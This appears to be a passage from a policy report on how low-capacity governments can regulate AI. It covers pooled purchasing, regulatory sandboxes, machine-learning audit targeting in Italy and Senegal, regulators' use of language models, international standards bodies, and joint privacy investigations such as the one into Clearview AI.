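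A small country has little bargaining power with a large supplier, so several could buy together. The World Bank suggests that governments jointly commit to buying only AI tools that meet common standards, for example on auditing. Its model is Gavi, which combines many countries' demand for vaccines. In Africa, eight countries had signed up to a joint purchasing scheme for medical products by October 2026 and another 15 intended to, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Pooled Procurement Mechanism Seeks to Lower Medical Product Costs* (2026). Contract rules, like a funder's conditions, cover only what the buyer pays for.

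### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a limited period in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision. It appeals to governments that are unsure what rules they need. The World Bank cites an analysis of six AI sandboxes, in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, which found them most useful for teaching officials how AI systems work.

Regulatory sandboxes are useful but can be expensive. Those for financial technology have each cost from about $25,000 to more than $1 million. The higher figure is most of the $1.2 million that Rwanda had raised for its whole AI policy by 2023. A sandbox also takes the few officials who understand the technology away from supervising products already in use. If those officials are passive, the companies may end up writing the rules. A sandbox covers only companies that volunteer. For a small regulator, it therefore makes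 most sense when there is one specific question to settle, such as whether an AI triage tool works in a local language.

### AI that helps the inspectors

AI might also make up for some of the missing inspectors. The clearest gain so far may be in Ghana, where customs revenue rose by half within weeks of Publican AI's introduction. But revenue can rise for other reasons, and some of the extra money may have come from traders the system overcharged.

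Research on tax audits gives mixed evidence. The economist Marco Battaglini and colleagues trained a model on past audits in Italy and estimated that letting it choose replacements for the least productive tenth of audits would increase detected evasion by over a third. They calculated this from past data, in a rich country with long records.

In a test in Senegal by Pierre Bachas, Anne Brockmeyer and colleagues, tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring formula chose the other half. Inspectors were less likely to carry out the audits the formula chose, and those audits found far less evasion. The researchers calculated that even a machine-learning model would have helped only moderately. Senegal had only recently digitised its tax data, and the inspectors knew things about local firms that the data didn't show. In Gujarat, too, the officials who chose which factories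 to inspect did much better than chance.

These results support the objection that AI strengthens states that already have good records. The World Bank also cites research on "counterproductive computing", in which collecting data for an algorithm takes overstretched officials away from their main work. A better list of suspects helps only if later steps, such as court rulings, can handle the extra cases. Suppose 20 inspectors audit 400 firms a year, and AI raises the share of audits that find a violation from 30% to 45%. They would find 180 violations instead of 120, but if the courts can decide only 100 cases a year, the number of penalties would stay the same.

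Language models may suit a weak regulator better than scoring systems, because some of their tasks need only the text of the case at hand, not old records. A model could translate complaints from a dozen languages and group the ones that describe the same fault, or point out that a supplier's contract includes no right to an audit. There is much less evidence on these uses than on tax scoring, but they are cheap to try, and an official can check a translation or a contract clause in minutes. A regulator that pastes citizens' complaints into a foreign chatbot would need to remove names first.

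### Help from other countries

Weak-capacity states have had little say in international work on AI. In 2024, a UN advisory body counted seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN system, including the OECD's principles and a G7 statement. Seven rich countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none. Of those 118, 92 belong to the UN's African and Asia-Pacific groups. The World Bank reports that only about a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards come from developing countries. The committee's standards affect what suppliers test before a product reaches a country such as Malawi.

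More seats would give these countries influence but not inspectors. In April 2025, 49 African countries endorsed a non-binding declaration calling for safeguards on AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the countries that ratify it, and countries outside Europe can join. Bangladesh has said it intends to ratify it. But each country has to put the convention into practice itself, so Bangladesh would still need the staff to do that.

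In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members include scientists from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) concludes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and calls for sustained investment in their ability to evaluate AI. The panel plans regular updates and shorter briefs on particular topics, which could save a small ministry from having to follow the research itself. However, the panel's mandate is limited to assessing evidence, so it can't recommend policy or inspect a system at a government's request.

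The closest parallel to a shared AI inspection team is the African Medicines Agency, which took almost seven years to start work after its treaty. As an early step, it launched a centre in Kigali on 27 October 2026 to identify gaps in regulators' skills and coordinate training, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026). AI regulators could begin joint training sooner because it needs no treaty, though newly trained specialists may leave for better-paid jobs.

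Regulators can also investigate together. More than 130 data protection authorities belong to the Global Privacy Assembly. Cooperation through it led Australia and Britain to jointly investigate Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs of people's faces from the internet and sold a face-matching service to police. A weak regulator that joined such a case could use evidence that its partners had the power and the staff to obtain. It would still have trouble collecting a fine. Italy fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and has not managed to enforce it.
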